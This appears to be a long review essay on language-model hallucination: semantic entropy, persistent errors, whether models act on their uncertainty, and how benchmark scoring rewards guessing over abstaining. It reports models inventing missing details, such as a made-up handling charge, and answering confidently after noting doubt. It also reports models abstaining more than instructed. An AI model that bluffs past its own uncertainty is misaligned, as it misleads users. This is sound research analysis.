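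Between 10% and 40% of these errors passed the threshold for high certainty. The study excluded questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, so this range is not a share of all errors. Any imperfect measure of certainty will put some errors on the wrong side of a threshold. To check that the high-certainty errors were more than noise, the team compared those under the child's introduction with those under a story about two students taking a test. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with semantic entropy as the measure, 17% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either introduction did so under both, compared with a 3% overlap between random subsets of the errors.

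Resampling with the same introduction would miss these errors because the model's answers differed between prompts rather than between random seeds. Asking the plain question would reveal many of them, since the model had learned the fact.

A model can also give the right answer substantial probability in the same run in which it answers wrongly. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. For instruction-tuned models, the total was at least 0.2 in 16% of the smallest models' errors and 47% of the largest Llama model's errors.

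In about 80% of those cases, the model began with a matching token and then continued incorrectly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that a model knows the surname. The other cases, in which the model picked a different first token, made up 3% to 10% of all errors. Repeated sampling should expose most of them. If correct first tokens have a total probability of 0.2, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten samples at temperature 1 will start with one of them.

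In instruction-tuned models, however, the wrong token's average probability in these cases rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 across the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 across the Llama models. In base models it stayed at about 0.30.

### Errors that persist when the prompt changes

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues classify a model's errors by repeating each question with different paraphrases, instructions and sampling settings, none of which add information. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If no version does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a "confabulation".

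Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Because other runs gave the right answer, the G12D answer in the sotorasib example is a confabulation in Farquhar's sense but a semantic illusion in Kim's terms. The two senses of "confabulation" can also overlap. Three different wrong birthdays for Kalai would fit both if no rewording ever produced the true date or an expression of doubt. Below, "confabulation" has Farquhar's meaning, and "persistent error" has Kim's. The wrong answers in a persistent error may differ from each other.

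The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions. With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows.

| Type of wrong answer | Answer-only instructions | With an added invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% |
| Right under some version | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but unsure under some version | 2% | 32% |

Most persistent errors no longer counted as persistent once one of the instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. This is some of the better evidence that these models had usable information about what they did not know. But the classification is generous, because a single "I don't know" among many replies is enough to stop an error from counting as persistent.

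A single right answer also doesn't show that the model had reliably stored the fact. For a typical question in the "right under some version" group, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%. Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses, especially when there are few plausible answers.

Across all the methods in the study, persistent errors were harder to detect than errors that some version corrected. Their detection rate was 6% lower under the answer-only instructions, and the gap widened with the invitation. The seven detectors based on uncertainty did not show this gap under the answer-only instructions, where they missed 34% of persistent errors and 36% of those that some version corrected. They missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained after the invitation, but this rate had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points across detectors,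 so the increase is suggestive at best.

### Errors built on earlier errors

In a long answer, a model draws on what it has already written, including its mistakes. If a biography gives a false year of birth, the model may use that year to calculate the subject's age at every later event. Those ages will be wrong, but repeated samples will probably agree on them if the false year stays in the context, because the arithmetic is simple.

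Chakrabarti (*Reliability Scales Inversely*, July 2026) tested whether semantic entropy still flags such errors. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked their claims by searching the web. Where several false claims came in a row, Chakrabarti compared the first with the ones that followed. For each claim, an entailment model classified each of 25 other answers to the prompt as supporting it, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim's score was the entropy of these classifications.

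| Model | First false claim | Following false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first ones, and there were nearly four times as many later claims. False claims also tended to follow one another. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after another false one for the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter model.

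It is unclear why the entropy fell. The 25 other answers were fresh runs from the original prompt, so they did not contain the first mistake. If a model invents a prize and then invents the ceremony where it was awarded, the other answers probably won't mention the prize or the ceremony. The entailment model will then return "neither" 25 times, and the entropy will be zero even though no other run supports the claim. A version of SelfCheckGPT that counts missing support as suspicious would flag the same claim. Chakrabarti does not directly compare detectors on these claims.

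Sampling many continuations of the text up to that point would better test whether the model has become certain of its mistake. The closest evidence in the study is next-token entropy, which jumped at the start of the first false claim and lost half of that increase in less than one token. We should expect some of that drop after any informative word, true or false, because the words that follow are usually easier to predict.

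### Disagreement without ignorance

Answers can also vary when the model knows all the relevant facts. London hosted the Summer Olympics in 1908, 1948 and 2012. If someone asks which year London hosted them, and ten runs give 2012 five times, 1948 three times and 1908 twice, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. All ten answers are right, but the score is the same as for the five-three-two split among Kalai's possible birthdays.

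The entropy can be divided into two parts. Let $I$ be the interpretation of the question and $A$ the answer. If different interpretations never lead to the same answer, then

$$H(A) = H(I) + H(A \mid I).$$

The first term on the right comes from the question and the second from the model. In the Olympics example, all the entropy is in the first term. Asking about a particular Games would remove it, but clarifying the question would not help a model that has never learned a person's birthday. Real questions don't list their interpretations, so a detector that only compares answers measures only the total entropy. Questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a French city, cause the same difficulty, and so does the failure to group "1998" with "1 October 1998" in the BSkyB case.

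A model can show low certainty on clear questions with one answer even when it can answer them correctly. Simhi and colleagues chose only questions the model had already answered correctly six times, yet many of its correct answers fell below their certainty threshold.

One way to separate the two sources is to ask the model which applies. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer a question, label it ambiguous or incomplete, or label it beyond the model's abilities. If a model got a sound question wrong, the correct label was "beyond the model's abilities". For questions that mainly require knowledge, the table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant cases a model found with how often it was right to use the label.

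| Model | Flaws in the question | Its own limits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |

All four were better at recognising a flawed question than at recognising their own limits, some by a wide margin. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. On mathematical problems, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognising its limits, while the reasoning version scored 0.0, although it solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems teaches a model to expect a solution, so it labels the question as flawed when it fails to find one. Reinforcement learning on altered mathematics problems improved the labels of two small Qwen3 models without reducing their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to questions about knowledge.

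The study tests whether models can name the source of their uncertainty, not how often ambiguity misleads a detector. Still, it shows that abstaining whenever sampled answers would disagree is too crude. When the question is ambiguous, the helpful response is usually to ask what the user means or to give all the answers.

### What share of errors the claim can cover

If disagreement is the signal for abstaining, the claim that a model had the information it needed to abstain can apply only to errors where its sampled answers disagree. No study directly measures what share of errors these are for a representative set of questions, but several put rough limits on it.

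Cheang and colleagues provide the most useful figures. Unassociated errors made up 84% of all errors for Llama 3 8B and 86% for Mistral 7B, but about 71% for Llama on the most popular subjects. These percentages probably somewhat overestimate the share of errors that sampling can reveal. The cut-off for associated errors was strict, and agreement among samples separated even unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.84. Weighting Llama's AUROCs for associated and unassociated errors by each kind's share of all errors gives $0.16 \times 0.62 + 0.84 \times 0.84 \approx 0.80$. This is very close to the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, so a roughly similar mixture of errors could account for their result.

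Llama 3 8B repeated 12% of its wrong answers identically in Li, Dai and Li's test, which suggests a similar limit. Disagreement in meaning could have revealed at most 88% of the errors, and fewer if the model also repeated some mistakes in different words.

A reasonable estimate is that the claim can apply to 70% to 85% of errors made by models of about 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The lower figure is more likely for well-known subjects. In Kim's second test, 96% of errors fell outside the persistent category, but that figure is too high to use here because one right answer or one admission of doubt was enough to exclude an error from the category.

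The share of errors that repeated sampling reveals is probably lower for larger models, because their varying errors become rarer while their consistent errors do not. None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026, so the size of the difference is a guess. The share could plausibly be half or less on questions about famous people and events, where a strong model has few gaps in its knowledge and many associations to misapply.

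## Whether models act on their uncertainty

The third link is the claim that a model's output policy fails to act on its uncertainty. In the most direct test so far, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, measured how confident models were in their answers and then gave them the option of not answering. Several models did act on their uncertainty, at least when they had that option. Other researchers have found models that write down a problem with a question and then answer it anyway.

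### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with one right answer and three wrong ones, which a language model wrote. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model answers 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the number of the option it chooses, rescaled so that confidence roughly matches accuracy.
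2. The model answers the same questions with a fifth option, which means abstaining.
3. The team pushes one model's activations towards higher or lower confidence and counts how often it abstains.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain whenever its confidence is below a stated threshold, from 0 to 100%.

Each answer is a single token, so this confidence is closely related to sampling consistency. Before the rescaling, a probability of 0.7 for option 2 means that about 70% of samples at temperature 1 would be option 2. The experiment therefore tests much the same signal that the detectors use, except that here a single run contains all of it.

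GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence in the first phase had been low. Three other factors could explain the abstentions: how hard the question was, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its topic and wording. In a statistical model that included all four, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other factor.

The team estimated from the fitted curve that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That figure is doubtful because the coefficients they print for a fit on confidence alone imply about 56%. GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, with a 10-point rise lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence alone left most of the variation in its decisions unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit).

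### What abstaining cost GPT-4o

The table shows results for three of the models when they could abstain. The last column is the share of answered questions that they got right.

| Model | Right, no option to abstain | Right, with option | Wrong, with option | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
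| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

GPT-4o's wrong answers fell by 22.9 points, from 36.3% of questions to 13.4%, but its right answers fell by 33.7 points. It lost about three right answers for every two wrong ones it avoided. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

If its other answers stayed the same, GPT-4o abstained on about 53% of the questions it had been getting right and 63% of those it had been getting wrong. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have left 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, which is not much worse than GPT-4o's actual result.

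Multiple choice makes abstention look somewhat worse than it would on open questions, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If all of GPT-4o's original errors were blind guesses, it would also have guessed right on another 12% of questions, and losing those answers matters little. Even then, more than 20 percentage points of the correct answers lost to abstention were not luck.

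GPT-4o's confidence scores could have supported a better policy for choosing which questions to answer. On the test questions, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746, according to the paper's supplement. (The main text gives 0.90, apparently for the separate set of questions used in the rescaling.) If the scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a program that refused the 56.6% of questions with the lowest scores would have been right on about 82% of the rest. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered. Some of the shortfall may come from answers that changed between phases, since GPT-4o's original choice remained its highest-rated of the four options on only 82% of questions.

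GPT-4o's abstentions also followed a much less accurate signal, its own stated confidence. In a separate run, the team showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o's ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.546, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after the team accounted for the probability-based confidence.

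### Steering activations and setting thresholds

For the third phase, the team used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to researchers. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, then subtracted the average activations for the second set from those for the first. Adding this difference to the model's activations on 500 other questions should make it more confident, and subtracting the difference should make it less confident.

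Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions when its activations were left unchanged, on 66.5% when they were pushed hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they were pushed hardest towards high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the activations' usual size, whereas the name-recognition experiments of Ferrando and colleagues needed changes about twice the usual size. The small size of the pushes makes it much less likely that the effect comes from driving the model into an unnatural state.

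It is less clear that the push changed the model's confidence in its answer. The team chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the direction built from them could partly represent a readiness to abstain. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. But that movement is nearly the same as abstaining less, so the analysis doesn't show whether confidence changed. Using a direction built from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a better test.

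The extra abstentions did not improve accuracy much. When Gemma abstained on two thirds of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them. This is about what one would expect, given that Gemma's confidence on these questions had an AUROC of only 0.63.

Probes of Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well, but they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. The information they found about correctness did not help predict abstention once the team controlled for confidence. Gemma seems to have based abstention on its confidence, with no separate access to whether its answer was right. The activations also contained other information that predicted abstention, which none of the team's measures explained.

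In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and more when their own confidence was low. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be undecided between answering and abstaining at 80% confidence when the threshold was also 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was undecided at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%, so all four were too cautious.

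With the first version of this prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can follow such a rule, but whether it does depends on the prompt's wording.

### How far the experiment reaches

The set-up made abstaining easy. It took one token, like every other answer, and the prompt listed it next to the real options. An open question comes with no such list. The prompt for the second phase also included the line "It's better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

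The team tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of what drives abstention, since 40 abstentions in 1,000 questions are few to analyse. But it limits the result to models already known to abstain when invited. Llama almost never abstained when given the same invitation, so the third link may hold in its case.

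### Noticing that information is missing and answering anyway

The strongest evidence that models fail to act on their uncertainty comes from questions that nobody could answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A response counted as abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing detail.

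AbstentionBench tested whether 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, would abstain from answering unanswerable questions. The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but hardly ever on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These reasoning models often invented details missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

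Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often that last pattern occurs. They gave two reasoning models mathematics, science, history and medical questions with essential information removed. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning contained an acknowledgement that something was missing, and whether the final response abstained.

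| Version | DeepSeek distilled 14B: noticed | Abstained | Qwen3 30B: noticed | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Told to check for missing information first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Trained to judge first, then solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The unmodified models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the problem. An instruction to check before answering raised that to 90% or more. It slightly lowered the share of right answers on sound questions, from 91.8% to 89.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen3. An instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks, so most of the original failure must have been in the models' policy on when to abstain.

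The figures for noticing cover only questions that lacked information. A model that routinely expresses doubt about whether a problem is complete would also score well, and ignoring most of those doubts would be correct.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that models often failed to abstain even when explicitly invited to. Their prompt told five reasoning models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem was unsolvable. On problems with a flaw such as a missing condition, abstention rates ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 54% for Qwen3 14B. One model invented a $9.99 handling charge to finish a calculation. In other cases, a model kept returning to the same flaw until it ran out of space.

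The team interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of space, it abstained correctly at at least one of these points. The team also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and they usually could. This is weaker evidence of awareness, because the request reveals that the problem has no answer.

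By the end of the reasoning, probes on the models' activations separated solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy in most cases. However, when the reasoning was interrupted, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in runs that ended badly than in runs that ended in abstention. Some failures may therefore reflect a weaker signal of uncertainty rather than a failure to act on a strong one.

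These studies concern flaws in the question. Ren and colleagues found that models recognise such flaws more easily than gaps in their own knowledge. The studies also don't measure disagreement among sampled answers, and a model that invents the same handling charge every time would show none.

### When a video does not show the outcome

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) ran a similar test on 16 vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. They generated 1,404 pairs of physics questions about simulated scenes. The outcome is clear in one version of each question and impossible to determine in the other, because a wall hides it, the video stops too early, or the question is about something the video can't show. The table compares an ordinary prompt with one that tells the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient.

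| Model | Abstained on unanswerable, ordinary prompt | With invitation | Abstained on answerable, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

When invited to abstain, the first three models made many more justified abstentions and few needless ones, so the invitation did more than make them less likely to answer in general. The small Gemma model abstained more often even when the answer was plainly visible.

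In Qwen3-VL 8B, probes could distinguish unanswerable from answerable cases even when the team used only cases where the model had wrongly given an answer. Probes trained on one kind of case and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.88, with a median of about 0.82. These figures are a little high because the team reported the best layer for each test.

Pramono and colleagues then shifted Qwen's activations in the direction that marks unanswerable cases. This raised abstention on answerable videos from only 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt, but from 11% to 54% with the prompt that invited abstention. They suggest that the ordinary prompt blocks the signal from reaching the output. In LLaVA-Video 7B, the shift worked equally well with both prompts, so any such blocking does not occur in every model.

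Qwen's result may not require a gate either. Going from 11% to 54% multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 9.5, and the same multiplication would raise an abstention rate of 0.1% to roughly 1%. The push may have been equally strong in both cases, but the model started much further from abstaining under the ordinary prompt.

### Agents that commit on empty evidence

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 models on questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline. The models gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when shown only the question, and in 54.0% when the prompt included a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a further test, a panel of invented numbers had almost the same effect as a real one (36.8% versus 37.6%).

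Models varied widely in how often they gave a probability. On similar questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, with the fullest panel, two OpenAI models always gave one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 86% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 71%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 49% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. All 12 models answered nearly every question that the panel did settle, and almost always correctly.

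When Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before acting, the overall rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models classified 90% of the full-panel questions as unknowable, and after doing so they almost never gave a probability. As in the study by Gu and colleagues, making the judgment explicit mostly closed the gap.

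"Commit" is a strong word for much of this behaviour, though, because any probability counted, including 50%. The rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count. A 55% chance of a price rise is close to "I don't know". The panel did mislead the models, since their probabilities were slightly worse than a constant 50% would have been, but only a small share of their answers were confident.

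### Whether hedges match disagreement

Abstention is only one way to express uncertainty. A model can also write that someone was "possibly" born on 3 July. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a way to check whether such hedges match a model's own uncertainty, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses it too. Each claim in an answer gets a decisiveness score $d_i$, for how certain it sounds, and a confidence score $c_i$, for how well it agrees with other sampled answers. For an answer with $n$ claims, the faithfulness score is

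$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|.$$

If half of a model's samples agree on 3 July and it states that date without hedging, then $d=1$, $c=0.5$ and the score is 0.5. The researchers average the scores within bands of confidence and then across the bands, so that a model can't do well just because most questions are easy. If the bands cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5 overall.

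Most of the evidence suggests that a model's hedging is a poor guide to its uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews 2025 studies that found models hedge little and use hedging words inconsistently. It also describes a 2023 study in which models that explained their reasoning stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the explanation's quality. Fine-tuning on answers with suitable hedges improves the match between hedging and uncertainty.

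Whether a model expresses its uncertainty also depends on the form of the response. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3 4B short stories about, for example, which of three boxes contains a pencil. When the story ruled out only one box, the model should have been uncertain, but it expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

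Strengthening 20 internal features linked to words such as "might" turned 30 of the 82 errors in the "I don't know" format into abstentions, but corrected only 1 of the 241 errors in the numerical format. The features therefore influenced both hedging and abstention, but had almost no effect on the model's habit of answering "5".

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that Qwen is certain by default and that a few features have to override this. Anthropic's researchers found the reverse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to decline to answer by default. The two studies used quite different tasks, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that all models share one mechanism.

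### How often current models abstain

Of the SimpleQA questions it did not get right, o4-mini answered about 99% wrongly and abstained on the rest. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the share answered wrongly was 33%. Gemini 4 Argon's share was 4% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has different questions, but the result shows that at least one leading model of late 2026 almost always abstains when it does not answer correctly.

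Comparing the two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. The one that abstains more had an error rate 49 points lower and an accuracy only 2 points lower. In the multiple-choice experiment, GPT-4o lost far more right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so they don't isolate the effect of abstaining, but they suggest that a model's ordinary abstention policy can be far more selective than GPT-4o's was.

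### Does an invitation explain the difference?

Most of these results fit together if a model abstains when the combined effect of its uncertainty and the prompt outweighs its tendency to answer. A prompt that encourages caution would then lead the model to abstain at a lower level of uncertainty. This would explain why GPT-4o's abstentions varied with its confidence, why the reasoning models mostly acted on missing information once told to look for it, and why "I don't know" became so much more common in Kim and colleagues' tests when the instructions allowed it.

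Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on the signal to some extent even without an invitation. With the ordinary prompt, it abstained on 30% of unanswerable cases and only 1.5% of answerable ones. The invitation multiplied its odds of abstaining by about 11 on unanswerable cases and 3 on answerable ones, so the signal then had more influence on its responses.

Inviting models to abstain is not always enough, either. An invitation barely changed Llama 3.1 70B's behavior, and the models tested by Liu and colleagues still attempted many unsolvable problems. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in 500 medical multiple-choice questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models they tested differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence.

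The third link is false as a general claim, since several models do act on their uncertainty, and some do so quite selectively when given a suitable prompt. A weaker claim is well supported, which is that many models by default give their uncertainty too little influence over whether they answer. The support is thinner for confabulation in particular, because the clearest failures to act involve flawed questions and missing evidence, where the problem is often visible in the prompt. On factual recall, GPT-4o acted on its confidence but used it inefficiently, and that confidence was only a moderate guide to error. Even if GPT-4o had used it better, it would still have been wrong on nearly one in five of the questions it answered.

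## Why models answer anyway, and what training can change

In many models, uncertainty has too little influence on whether they answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have inadvertently trained them to behave this way. They published this argument as a preprint in September 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* in 2026. In their account, learning to predict text leads a base model to guess at facts it has never seen, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing over abstaining.

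### Why text prediction produces false birthdays

Even if every birthday in a model's training text is correct, the text will leave out most people's birthdays, and the model can't work out the missing ones because birthdays follow no pattern. If someone asks about a missing birthday, the model can avoid a likely error only by abstaining. But it has learned to imitate text in which people who write about a birthday usually state it, so it will usually state one too.

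The training text gives a clue to how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a series will be new by taking the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday found nowhere else in it, about 20% of further statements would give birthdays the model has never seen. The model may well have memorised the facts that appeared once, but they indicate how many others never appeared.

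Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a simplified world in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, and let $k$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

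For birthdays, $k$ is 364. If $s$ is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the error rate is at least about 19% minus $\delta$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses and the training responses are ones to which the model gives a probability above $1/k$. A base model should have a small $\delta$, because otherwise a simple rescaling of its probabilities would lower its training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration for much the same reason. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large, so the theorem allows it. Kalai and colleagues therefore don't regard hallucination as inevitable, and they expect a well-behaved model to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

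The theorem does not explain some errors. Models often invent references, even though web pages, CVs and other papers usually mention a published work several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on facts it hasn't learned, but the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

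A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some $t$ between 0 and 1, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ and abstain when it doesn't.

Whether a model should give an answer with a 60% chance of being right depends on $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points and the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. If $t$ is 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer. A test can set the same thresholds by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and errors carry no penalty, the expected score for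 answering is 0.6, so the model should again abstain.

### How developers score their models

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a guess could still outscore "I don't know". Some developers penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which sets $t$ at 0.5.

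To show how much the marking matters, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They first asked the plain questions, then added that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. (The figures for plain questions differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI published in 2025.)

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
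| Plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini moves ahead once both models are guessing.

The change in GPT-5-mini's results also shows that it abstained selectively. It was right on 43% of the plain questions it chose to answer. When it guessed on nearly all the rest, its right answers rose by only 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had been declining. Evidently, a model that answers only once can still separate the questions it is likely to get right from the others quite well.

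Kalai and colleagues call a test an "open rubric" evaluation if its prompt states the scoring for errors and abstentions. They propose converting existing benchmarks to this form, so that a model could guess when guessing is appropriate and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. They tested four leading models of late 2025 this way, with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which a program abstains if a model's two answers disagree. The table gives average scores when an error loses 1 point.

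| Model | Penalty unstated | Penalty stated | Unstated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, briefly stating the penalty in the prompt raised the score about as much as comparing two answers did. With that prompt, these models could avoid many errors without a second answer.

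They still answered far too often when errors carried larger penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the prompt offered 75% credit for abstaining. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice test, by contrast, abstained too often.

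When errors carry no penalty, the gain of one or two points in accuracy that Kalai and colleagues report for open rubrics comes from giving the model two attempts. For that condition, they replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for their claim that the check improves scores even without a penalty, which would remove the conflict between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

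### Proof, data and hypothesis

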